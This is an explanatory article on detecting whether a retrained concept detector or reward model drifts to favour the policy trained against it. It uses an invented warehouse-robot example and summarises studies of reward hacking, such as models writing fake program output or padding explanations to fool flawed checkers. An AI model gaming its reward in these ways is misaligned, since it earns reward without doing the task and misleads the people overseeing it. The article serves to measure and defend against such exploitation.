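# Testing whether a retrained concept detector's changes consistently favour the policy optimized against it

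## A detector that is retrained while a policy is paid by it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine's actions are scored with a number called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The rule the machine learns for choosing its actions is called its policy. In a video game, a program can read the reward off the screen, but a warehouse robot has no such score, so somebody has to turn a goal such as "move parcels without damaging them" into a reward that a computer can calculate from camera images thousands of times a day.

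In a common solution, people write the goal in fixed words, and a trained model called a concept detector decides from the images whether the concept named in the goal, here "damaged", applies in each case. The reward is then calculated from these verdicts. The wording of the goal can therefore stay the same for years while the behaviour that earns reward changes every time the developers retrain the detector.

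Reward machines formalize the same structure. A reward machine is a diagram of states and transitions that gives reward as events occur. Its rules refer only to named propositions, such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office", and a separate labelling function determines which propositions hold in the current state of the world. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning these machines assume a perfect labelling function. They drop this assumption because real sensors and AI models make mistakes. One of their standard tasks gives a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. If the labelling function wrongly reports that the agent is at the coffee machine, the agent can collect the reward by going to the office without ever getting coffee, even though the reward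 machine's rules are unchanged.

The concept "damaged" is harder to label than "at the coffee machine". *Kaputt* (2025), a dataset of photographed retail items, defines a major defect as one that compromises the item's integrity or risks doing so, and a minor defect as one that leaves the item "not pristine but potentially acceptable", such as a small dent in cardboard. Three annotators labelled each image, and the majority label was used. Some labels were still wrong and were later corrected by hand. In some cases the defect was invisible to the camera, in others it was so faint that annotators overlooked it, and in others the image showed an obvious oddity that might or might not count as a defect. Wayfair's *Real-Time Package Damage Detection at Scale* describes a working conveyor-belt detector built to a house rule that counts punctures, tears and significant crushing as damage, but not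 minor scratches. Two people labelling the same image disagreed 16% of the time on whether it showed any damage.

### The parcel robot

In an invented example, a robot arm lifts parcels out of a bin and sets them on a belt. It earns 1 point for each parcel it moves and loses 5 for each parcel the detector flags as damaged.

Version 1 of the detector has two faults. It flags parcels whose tape is merely scuffed, which is overbreadth (applying a concept to cases that do not fall under it), and it misses corners that are crushed flat without splitting the cardboard. The robot's policy was trained with version 1. Gripping a parcel hard by the corner is fast, and over many thousands of lifts, training favoured the grips that brought no penalty. The robot now crushes many corners, mostly flat, which is an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

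Both faults are plausible. Mitash, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARMBench*, recorded a robot arm at work in an Amazon warehouse and collected thousands of cases in which the arm had opened a package or pulled it apart. Their baseline image detector caught 73% of these packaging defects and raised false alarms on 5% of normal picks. They write that warehouses typically need a detection rate above 95% and a false alarm rate below 1%, and that a missed defect costs more than a false alarm. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained real robots on the output of a learned success classifier and warned that such agents "quickly capitalize on any imperfections in the learned classifier".

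Their remedy was to keep retraining the classifier. Between 25 and 75 times in a run, the robot showed a person an image to label as a success or failure. It picked the images that the classifier scored as most likely to be successes, rather than random ones or those the classifier was least sure about, because an exploited error has to be among them. The classifier then learned from the label, and the robot carried on practising.

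Language-model developers run a larger version of the same loop. They collect human judgments on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them, optimize the policy again, and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The reward model became harder to exploit with each round, though the gains shrank after the third and some exploitation remained after the fourth. However, the labels came from a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judges, and its preferences were treated as the truth, so every correction was right by construction.

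A warehouse has no gold model, so it relies on staff to supply correct labels. At Wayfair, parcels that the detector flags go to a side lane, where workers inspect them and log what repair they needed. The company uses these logs to refine the detector. Wayfair's detector doesn't train a robot, but suppose the developers of the parcel robot also gather corrected labels and use them to train version 2 of their detector.

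Version 2 correctly stops flagging scuffed tape, but it also wrongly passes many crushed corners with split cardboard that version 1 caught. Both changes raise the robot's reward, even though its movements haven't changed.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A flip is a case where the new version of the detector gives a different verdict from the old one. Developers usually check whether the new version scores better on a fixed test set, and rarely examine flips one at a time. Version 2 scores much better than the old version on such a test.

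Say the test set holds 1,000 photographs taken when people moved the parcels, so few show crushed corners. A second batch of 1,000 shows parcels the robot has handled.

| Invented example | Parcels | Flagged by version 1 | Flagged by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, scuffed tape only | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Test set, crushed corner | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Robot's parcels, scuffed tape only | 100 | 80 | 5 |
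| Robot's parcels, crushed corner | 200 | 60 | 20 |

The two versions agree on the remaining parcels of each batch and make the same 16 mistakes there. Version 1 therefore gets 80 + 4 + 16 = 100 test photographs wrong, an accuracy of 90.0%. Version 2 gets 5 + 8 + 16 = 29 wrong, or 97.1%. If version 2 had judged the crushed corners as version 1 did, its accuracy would have been 97.5%. The harm is therefore 0.4 of a percentage point, while overall accuracy still rises by 7.1 points.

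The harm is much larger on the robot's own parcels. Out of every thousand, 75 scuffed parcels and 40 with crushed corners lose their flags. At 5 points each, that is 575 extra points, 200 of them for parcels with crushed corners.

The developers should have used fresher photographs, but that would not have helped here. Even on the robot's own parcels, accuracy rises from 76.4% to 79.9%, because the tape correction outweighs the new misses. The problem is that accuracy combines the two changes, whichever photographs it is measured on.

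Something close to this has happened with real reward models. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues told a robot in words to open the middle drawer and let a learned model called Robometer score the camera frames. They measured Robometer's accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over all failures Robometer managed .850. Against the particular failure of opening the wrong drawer it managed .539, barely better than a coin toss. The two figures are compatible because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

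overall = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against all other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which was about 17% before training. Most of the other failures were feeble attempts that any scorer would rate low. The AUROC for these other failures was above .9, which kept the average high.

Luo and colleagues then trained the robot on Robometer's scores. This raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer openings roughly unchanged, so the learned reward caused the increase. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. The reward model's accuracy and the robot's success rate both looked good, so neither would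 have revealed the problem. The experiment bears on how a good average can hide an exploited error, but Robometer was frozen throughout, so there is no second version of the detector and there are no flips to examine.

### Three explanations of a flip

Researchers who study model updates count flips, but they sort them by correctness. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip as the reverse. Negative flips occur even when an update clearly improves the model. In one ImageNet experiment in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), a plain update cut the error on the original image classes from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images still went from right to wrong.

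When a detector determines a robot's reward, we need to know how a flip affects that reward as well as whether the flip is correct. A favourable flip raises the reward of the policy optimized against the old detector, and an unfavourable flip lowers it. Positive and negative flips can each be favourable or unfavourable. When version 2 stops flagging scuffed tape, the flip is positive and favourable, and when it stops flagging a split corner, the flip is negative but still favourable. If it had begun to catch corners crushed flat, those flips would have been positive and unfavourable.

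One explanation for a flip is random error, meaning error whose chance depends only on whether the parcel is truly damaged. Any retraining causes some flips of roughly this kind. Yan and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both scored 78.3%, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the validation images.

Another explanation is that the update repaired the detector, so the old verdict was wrong and the new one is right. Repair often takes reward away from a policy that didn't deserve it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy on a flawed reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction from them. In one test environment, the flawed reward was average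 speed on a motorway, and the trained vehicles earned it by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody else could merge. The method tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour rather than raise the reward of the preferred one, which suits errors of that sort. In the scuffed tape case, by contrast, the detector was overbroad and the robot was losing points for sound parcels, so a correct repair has to give those points back. A rise in the robot's reward is therefore not enough by itself to show that an update was wrong.

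The remaining explanation is laundering, in which wrong relabelings are recorded as corrections. These labels are then used as ground truth in the next round of training, which moves the detector's boundary towards what the policy exploits.

This can happen without a culprit, though the word suggests one. The robot's policy is a rule for moving an arm and contains no plan to influence labels. The labelers may be carefully applying a vague term. But a robot that crushes corners will fill the labeling queue with crushed corners, many of which will look like the small dents that *Kaputt* classifies as minor defects. Some labelers will accept them. These mistakes matter more than evenly spread ones would because they are concentrated on the kind of parcel the robot produces in bulk, and the feedback between policy and detector can then amplify them.

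Laundering and the repair of overbreadth therefore look the same from the robot's side, since each removes penalties. Telling them apart takes two questions:

1. Do the flips favour the policy more than they should?
2. If so, are they right?

Counting reward can show whether the flips favour the policy, without anyone having to decide whether a crushed corner is damage. The count has to be compared with an estimate of how much the robot would gain or lose from a retraining in which nothing favoured it. Deciding whether the flips are right takes human judgment, and the people judging must use the same definition of "damaged" throughout.

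Neither question is much use alone. Developers who checked only whether flips increased the robot's reward would reject the tape repair along with the corner errors. If they checked only correctness, they would find that 75 of the 115 flips on the robot's parcels were right, and might well attribute the other 40 to the usual churn. Asking both questions would show that all 40 errors increased the robot's reward, which makes the usual churn an unlikely explanation.

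The full test has no standard published form, though its parts exist separately. Yan and colleagues and Ricci and colleagues compare successive versions of a model, but no policy earns reward from their classifiers. Luo and colleagues study a policy that exploits a detector, using only one version of the detector. Singh and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues retrain the detector while a policy learns from it, as happens with the parcel robot, but they assume the new labels are correct. The combined procedure has to be derived from these parts, and no experiment has yet tested it.

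## Random errors, systematic errors and errors that favour the policy

A detector's new mistakes can all run in one direction without being evidence of laundering. Laundering does move the boundary between "damaged" and "undamaged" in one direction, and random errors should scatter. But many errors that have nothing to do with the robot also run in one direction, so the direction of version 2's 40 new mistakes, which all pass a damaged parcel, is not enough to show laundering.

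The chance of a random error depends only on whether a parcel is actually damaged, so a version 2 that missed damage at random would miss torn parcels and crushed corners at the same rate. Random errors needn't split evenly between wrong flags and wrong passes. When most parcels are sound, a detector that errs at the same rate on sound and damaged parcels will wrongly flag more parcels than it wrongly passes.

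A systematic error depends on some other feature of the case and recurs wherever that feature is present. Suppose evening light through the loading doors hides water stains, so the detector passes soaked parcels after six o'clock. These errors all remove penalties, but they don't depend on the policy, since they would occur just as often if people were moving the parcels.

A systematic error favours the policy when the robot's behaviour repeatedly produces the feature that triggers the error. For example, the detector misses crushed corners, which are twenty times as common among the robot's parcels as among parcels that people move. If the robot lifted parcels with suction cups instead, the detector would have the same fault, but the robot would gain almost nothing from it. Whether a systematic error favours a policy therefore depends on both the policy and the detector.

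### Labels that are wrong mostly one way

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) provides a real case of lopsided errors that no policy caused. The errors are in the labels of POPE, a benchmark that tests whether image-reading models can tell if a named object appears in a photograph. POPE's labels come from MSCOCO, an established image collection. For *RePOPE*, two people rechecked all 500 photographs and agreed on new labels.

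They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. They removed another 13.8% of the "yes" labels and 4.3% of the "no" labels as too ambiguous to settle. Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from look-alikes and related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels came from objects that the original annotators had overlooked, such as a person behind glass. Each version of the benchmark has 1,500 questions labelled "yes" and 1,500 labelled "no", so the correction changed about 140 labels from "yes" to "no" and about 25 from "no" to "yes".

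The original annotators were only listing the objects in photographs, and scooters look like motorcycles regardless of who benefits from the confusion. A developer who looked only at the direction of this revision would still find it very suspicious.

The correction still helped some models and hurt others. On the benchmark's main score, averaged over its three versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth out of 17, while PaliGemma2-3B rose from fourteenth to fourth. On the original benchmark, InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" 54% of the time and PaliGemma2-3B 41%, so removing many false "yes" labels probably helped the model that answered "yes" less often. A policy can therefore gain by luck when a revision changes labels mostly in one direction, and a single gain is weak evidence that anything is steering the labels in its favour.

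### What a policy does with an error

Luck matters less once training starts, because a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this makes. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A checking program, or verifier, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then planted errors in the verifier. Because they could always calculate the right total, they could track the models' true performance as well as the corrupted reward throughout training.

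In some runs the checker accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers at random, or rejected 20% or 50% of right ones. In others its errors depended on a feature of the answer, such as whether it contained a particular word or was a near miss. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model solved on a single try.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
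| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true total | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
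| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, and the models still ended fairly close to where they would have with a perfect checker. The clearest exception was OLMo under 50% random rejection. Wrongly rejecting a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to stop using that format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

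A checker that wrongly accepted near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. This form of training reinforces the better-scoring answers to the same sum, so it teaches the models nothing when every answer scores 1. The word "Certainly", which the models put in front of mostly sound reasoning, also led to a plateau.

The word "python" caused a collapse. The models stopped doing the arithmetic and learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output.

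A damage detector makes a wrong acceptance when it passes a damaged parcel and a wrong rejection when it flags a sound one. Laundering adds wrong acceptances, the kind of systematic error that did serious harm. Overbreadth adds wrong rejections. A policy can often work around those, but a robot can't avoid scuffed tape if the parcels arrive that way.

### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

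A checker's error rate is measured on a particular set of answers. The rate stays the same as the model changes if the errors are random, but if they are systematic, it can start low and rise as the model produces more of the answers that the checker gets wrong.

Egashira and colleagues showed that the starting error rate can be misleading. The near-miss checker accepted answers in a band on both sides of the true total. They removed half of the band, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the total or only below it. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the training results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided band steadily pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

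They also looked for something that would predict the outcome better. For any phrase t, they collected the answers that contained it and calculated its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

Here A*(y) measures how good an answer truly is compared with the model's other answers to the same sum. It is the answer's true reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A negative C(t) means answers with the phrase tend to be worse than those without it.

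They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it cut the true success rate to 2%, as the model ended up repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. That model reached 89%, about as good as with a perfect checker, because it never adopted the phrase. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage of 0.27, and its model levelled off at 68%.

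So the starting frequency of an error matters, but only in combination with what else the model does when it triggers the error. The policy also has to be able to find the error. In a repeat of the "python" experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never produced the word during training and learned normally. The same fault had ruined two other models, but an audit that looks only at the detector would produce the same result in both cases.

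The general pattern held over repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the sums were short, the errors were made by hand, and the checker was never retrained, so the experiment can't show how errors enter a detector through its own corrections.

### How much random error is tolerable

A little arithmetic explains why random errors do so little harm. Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones. On average, a right answer earns 1 − r and a wrong answer earns a, so the advantage of being right is

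J = 1 − a − r

If the checker flips 40% of its verdicts, a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. Right answers still earn more, but the gap is smaller than with a perfect checker, so the model should learn the same thing more slowly. At 50% the gap disappears, and beyond that wrong answers earn more.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found a good deal of support for this account. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Without any flips, it reached 75.85%.

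However, the survey also lists exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts slow learning at worst. In another study, flipping every reward in up to 15% of answer groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. A study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the original model found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, though part of the loss may come from omitting a standard stabilizing step. Random error can therefore do real damage, even though it gives the policy no particular error to exploit.

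The survey also covers systematic errors that a policy can't exploit, which are the closest match to the soaked parcels. In one case, coding tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on fresh problems by only 0.20. These errors all nominally favoured the model, but they didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors determines the kind of damage they do, and their rate determines how much. The evidence they collected seems to support this, but it is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

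### The signed gap

An error rate counts mistakes without recording which way they go. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measure both:

absolute gap = average of |verdict − truth|

signed gap = average of (verdict − truth)

The checker is called optimistic if the signed gap is positive, meaning it gives higher scores than the work deserves, and pessimistic if the gap is negative.

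The researchers trained language models to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. The system's rules covered 124,416 situations, so the researchers could calculate which features had decided each case, and so how good each explanation was. They then degraded the checker in seven ways and trained a model against each version.

One degraded checker tested only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. Citing every feature always passes that test, so the model padded its explanations. The model's score from this checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With another checker, which randomly misread 30% of the features, the true score fell further, to 0.641. But the random checker more often scored the worse of two explanations higher, 31% of the time against 21% for the first checker.

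To separate these effects, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the relation

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is how often the checker prefers the worse explanation and u is the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough to teach the model anything. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did about 2.3 times more damage when the checker was too generous. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the difference therefore seems fairly solid, while its size is anyone's guess. The damage from the padding checker was positive in all ten repeat runs, but it was less than half as large as in the original.

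The sign of a checker's error is not enough to tell whether the error does harm. A checker working from an outdated set of rules ended up scoring the model more than 0.3 below its true level, yet caused no harm because it still ranked the explanations almost correctly. The sign can also change with the cases. A language model used as a checker appeared to score too high at the start of training, but had a signed gap of −0.067 on a sample of the training cases. It also did no measurable harm.

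For the parcel detector, a verdict of "undamaged" counts as 1 and "damaged" as 0. The table is based on the thousand parcels from the robot in the earlier example, and on the assumption that the 16 mistakes both versions make are split evenly between wrong flags and wrong passes.

| Invented example | Sound parcels flagged | Damaged parcels passed | Absolute gap | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
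| Version 1 | 88 | 148 | 0.236 | +0.060 |
| Version 1 with only the tape repaired | 13 | 148 | 0.161 | +0.135 |
| Version 2 | 13 | 188 | 0.201 | +0.175 |

The middle row shows a problem with using the signed gap as an alarm. Repairing the tape is correct, but it more than doubles the signed gap, because the wrong flags on scuffed tape had been cancelling out some of the missed corners. The laundered corners then raise it further, so a rise in the signed gap could come from either the repair or the laundering.

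The change in the signed gap is still useful. Subtracting version 1's gap from version 2's cancels the true values and leaves only the average change in verdict. That change is 0.115, or 115 lost flags per thousand parcels, which accounts for the robot's 575 extra points.

### The same question about people

For decades, psychologists have asked a version of this question about their own work, namely whether researchers' mistakes tend to favour their hypotheses. Robert Rosenthal, who studied how experimenters influence their results, tallied the recording errors in a few experiments chosen for convenience rather than at random. The errors favoured the researchers' hypotheses more than chance would explain, but Rosenthal made no claims beyond that sample.

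*The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2011) reports a larger check of published articles. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, how much data went into it) and a p-value, which by convention counts as significant below .05. The statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it. The check has to allow for rounding. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, a related study, gives the example of a t statistic of 2.3 with 15 degrees of freedom and a reported p of .034. The recalculated p is .0362, but this is not an error because the 2.3 could have been rounded from 2.34.

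The researchers checked 281 articles from two random samples, one from high- and low-impact journals and the other from recent psychology articles. About 18% of the results were reported incorrectly, and about 15% of the articles had at least one error that changed a conclusion from significant to non-significant or the reverse. These errors were "often in line with researchers' expectations".

This is close to the test a detector needs, since it checks both whether a result is wrong and whom the error helps. Researchers can also use arithmetic to check whether a p-value matches its statistic, an advantage the parcel developers lack. But a mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, as *The Search for Significance* points out. An unmentioned one-sided test, which halves the p-value, can also look like a mistake in the researchers' favour. Bakker and Wicherts requested the raw data behind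 articles with errors to find the cause, but only 24% of authors sent it.

Judging whether errors favour researchers also requires knowing how often errors would suit them by chance. In an invented set of 1,000 results, 750 are truly significant and 2% of each kind are misreported at random. This turns 15 significant results into non-significant ones and 5 non-significant results into significant ones. Among the results reported as significant, 0.7% are then wrong, against 5.8% of those reported as non-significant. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked over 250,000 p-values by computer and found instead that errors that could change the conclusion were more common among results reported as significant. Random misreporting would not produce that pattern if most of the underlying results are significant,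 as in the invented set.

Errors in published papers can tend to favour the result researchers wanted even if nobody cheats and mistakes are equally common in both directions. Researchers may check a disappointing result more carefully than a welcome one, and journals may be less likely to publish a paper whose error made the result disappointing.

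## Measuring how far a detector's changes favour the policy

Working out whom a psychology paper's errors favour takes some guesswork about what the researchers hoped to find. With a detector the direction is easy to calculate, because the developers can run both versions on the same images and see how each parcel's reward changes. For a case x, here one handled parcel, let

s(x) = reward under version 2 − reward under version 1

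If the goal rewards a concept, s is positive when version 2 applies the concept more readily. "Damaged" carries a penalty, so s is instead positive when version 2 applies it less readily. The simplest unit for s is the flag: a parcel scores +1 if it loses its flag, −1 if it gains one, and 0 if the verdict stays the same. Each flag is worth 5 points.

The policy's gain is the average of s over the cases the policy produces. In the earlier example, the robot's gain was 0.115 lost flags per parcel.

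A more lenient detector would benefit anyone who handles parcels, so a positive gain doesn't show that the changes favour the robot in particular. The developers need a comparison policy that nobody optimized against the detector, such as the untrained robot or the people who used to do the job. In the earlier example, the retrained detector raised 79 fewer flags on the thousand parcels that people moved, so their gain was 0.079. The robot's gain was 0.036 larger, and all of the difference came from crushed corners, because flags for scuffed tape fell by 75 in both batches.

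### The difference as a covariance

Let p(x) be how often the optimized policy produces case x, and q(x) how often the comparison policy does. The density ratio is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A ratio of 4 means the optimized policy produces the case four times as often. Three steps then give the difference between the two gains.

1. The optimized policy's gain is the sum of p(x)s(x) over all cases. Since p(x) = q(x)w(x), this equals the sum of q(x)w(x)s(x), which is the average of w × s over the comparison policy's cases.
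2. The average of w over the comparison policy's cases is the sum of q(x)w(x), or simply the sum of p(x), which is 1.
3. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For w and s, that is the optimized policy's gain minus 1 × the comparison policy's gain.

So

gain of optimized policy − gain of comparison policy = Cov(w, s)

with the covariance taken over the comparison policy's cases. It is positive if version 2 tends to raise the reward of the cases that the optimized policy produces unusually often.

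Biologists have long used the same identity. In *The Price equation program* (2018), w is an organism's relative fitness and the other quantity is a trait, such as height. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, its average shifts in one generation by the covariance of fitness and trait. The identity doesn't explain why the two are correlated. According to *Natural selection. V* (2012), to call selection a covariance is "simply to express an algebraic relation". Likewise, a positive covariance for the detector shows that its changes are correlated with the robot's habits, but not how that correlation arose or whether the new verdicts are right.

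The identity also appears in work that estimates one policy's performance from records of another. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) treats the covariance as an unwanted error from leaving out a weight, whereas for the detector it is the quantity of interest. Nobody seems to have applied the identity to a retrained detector and the policy trained on the previous version.

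### Three kinds of parcel

In a new invented example, the developers make a smaller update to the detector. The table shows how often each policy produces each of three kinds of parcel, and the average s for each kind.

| Invented example | Comparison policy's parcels | Optimized policy's parcels | w | Average s | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed tape | 20% | 20% | 1 | +0.05 | 0 |
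| Crushed corner | 10% | 40% | 4 | +0.06 | +0.0180 |
| Intact | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | −0.005 | +0.0015 |

The gains are

optimized: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.4 × (−0.005) = 0.032

comparison: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.7 × (−0.005) = 0.0125

and the difference is 0.0195, or about 98 points per thousand parcels.

Scuffed tape adds 0.010 to each gain. That is nearly a third of the optimized policy's gain and most of the comparison policy's, but it doesn't affect the difference between them because scuffed tape is equally common under both policies. Crushed corners contribute 0.018 to the difference, which is the extra 30% of parcels times 0.06. The remaining 0.0015 comes from intact parcels. Version 2 wrongly flags slightly more of these, and the robot loses less from this because fewer of its parcels are intact.

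The tape repair cancels out only because the robot doesn't scuff more tape than people do. If the robot's grip also scuffed tape, a correct repair would raise the difference just as a wrong one would.

### Flips or scores

Counting flips is enough if the reward depends only on the detector's verdict, but many learned rewards use its raw score. Suppose the detector gives damage a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5, and the robot's reward is reduced by 5 times that score. If a crushed corner's score drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the corner keeps its flag, yet the robot gains 2 points. Another corner whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 loses its flag, but the robot gains only 0.1 points. Developers should calculate s from whichever number the training uses.

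Score changes are worth recording even when the reward depends on verdicts. A type of corner that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55 in successive versions has produced no flips so far, but it probably will soon. Flips are easier to check, because a judge can look at a parcel and decide whether it should have been flagged, but not whether its score should have been 0.70 or 0.65.

Scores also need a common scale. If version 2 lowers every damage score by the same amount, both policies gain equally, so the difference between them stays the same. If version 2 spreads its scores more widely, the difference can change even though the detector ranks the parcels in the same order. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by rescaling every reward model's scores with the same two constants, taken from the original model.

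### Weighting one policy's cases or sampling from both

Developers could use the covariance formula to estimate the robot's gain without running the robot. They would collect parcels only from the comparison policy and weight each one by w.

This works only if the comparison policy sometimes produces every case that the optimized policy does. Otherwise, computing w would require dividing by zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call this condition full support in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* and prove that when it fails, the weighted estimate is wrong by exactly the average reward from the missing actions, however much data there is. Suppose 5% of the robot's parcels are crushed at two opposite corners, which never happens when people carry them, and version 2 removes the flags from a fifth of these. The weighted estimate then misses 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, about half of the difference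 in the three-parcel example.

A clumsy comparison policy can therefore be more useful than a careful one, because it damages parcels in more ways. Similarly, in work on reward repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that an untrained, random reference policy worked about as well as a realistic one. They concluded that the range of situations a reference policy covered mattered more than its skill.

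Even with full support, weighting can waste most of the data. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is roughly how many cases drawn directly from the optimized policy would give an equally precise estimate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives the standard formula for S weighted cases:

effective sample size = S / (1 + variance of w)

In the three-parcel example, the variance of w is 1.03, so a thousand parcels from the comparison policy give about as precise an estimate as 493 from the robot. In the earlier example, parcels with crushed corners made up 1% of those that people moved and 20% of the robot's. If the developers weight by kind of parcel there, the effective sample size falls to 215.

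The estimate for crushed corners rests on only ten of the 215 parcels in the sample. Four of the ten lost their flags and, at a weight of 20 each, contribute 0.08 of the estimated gain of 0.155. The robot's true gain was 0.115, because only a fifth of its own crushed corners lost their flags. If two more or two fewer of the ten parcels had lost their flags, the estimate would have moved by 0.04, more than the difference between the robot and people.

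The formula can't reveal this because it uses only the weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found that its derivation drops the quantity being averaged, so the same weights can work well for one average and very badly for another. The result also never falls below 1, even when the estimate's true variance is infinite. Survey statisticians use a closely related formula that assumes the weights and the outcome are uncorrelated (*balance*, 2023), but for the detector, the developers are trying to measure that correlation.

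Sampling from both policies is usually better. The developers let the robot and the comparison policy handle similar bins, run both versions of the detector on all the parcels, and subtract one policy's average from the other's. They don't need weights or full support, or an estimate of w, which is difficult to get for a robot because the probability of a lift is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of small movements. They need parcels that the robot has handled, but a warehouse with a working robot has plenty.

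Direct sampling also avoids relying on a list of known kinds of parcel. Wang and colleagues compared two ways to forecast how a language model would respond to an edited reward model. One used the change in reward for whole answers, and the other used only the changes in reward for listed features, such as headers and bullet points. The whole-answer forecast explained 82% of the changes in the language model's behaviour after 200 training steps, and the feature-based forecast explained 50%. Most of the gap came from answer length, which wasn't on the list.

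### Where to measure

The gain depends on which cases the developers collect. Cases produced by the current policy are the easiest to get, and they show directly who benefits from the update today. Developers can also use them to learn a good deal about what further training will do. Wang and colleagues made their forecasts using only the two reward models' scores on answers from the current policy, with 16 answers to each of 200 prompts. For each feature, they calculated the covariance between the feature and the change in reward among answers to the same prompt. They fixed the forecasts before starting 54 training runs, and correctly forecast the direction of all 20 changes on which the forecasts for their six starting policies agreed. They had excluded two of the eight edited reward models, under a rule set in advance, because the answers grew uncontrollably long.

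Luo and colleagues also had success with a check based on the initial policy's behaviour. Their rule was that training makes an outcome more common if the reward model scores it above the outcomes it would replace. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The rule held in all nine studies they tried.

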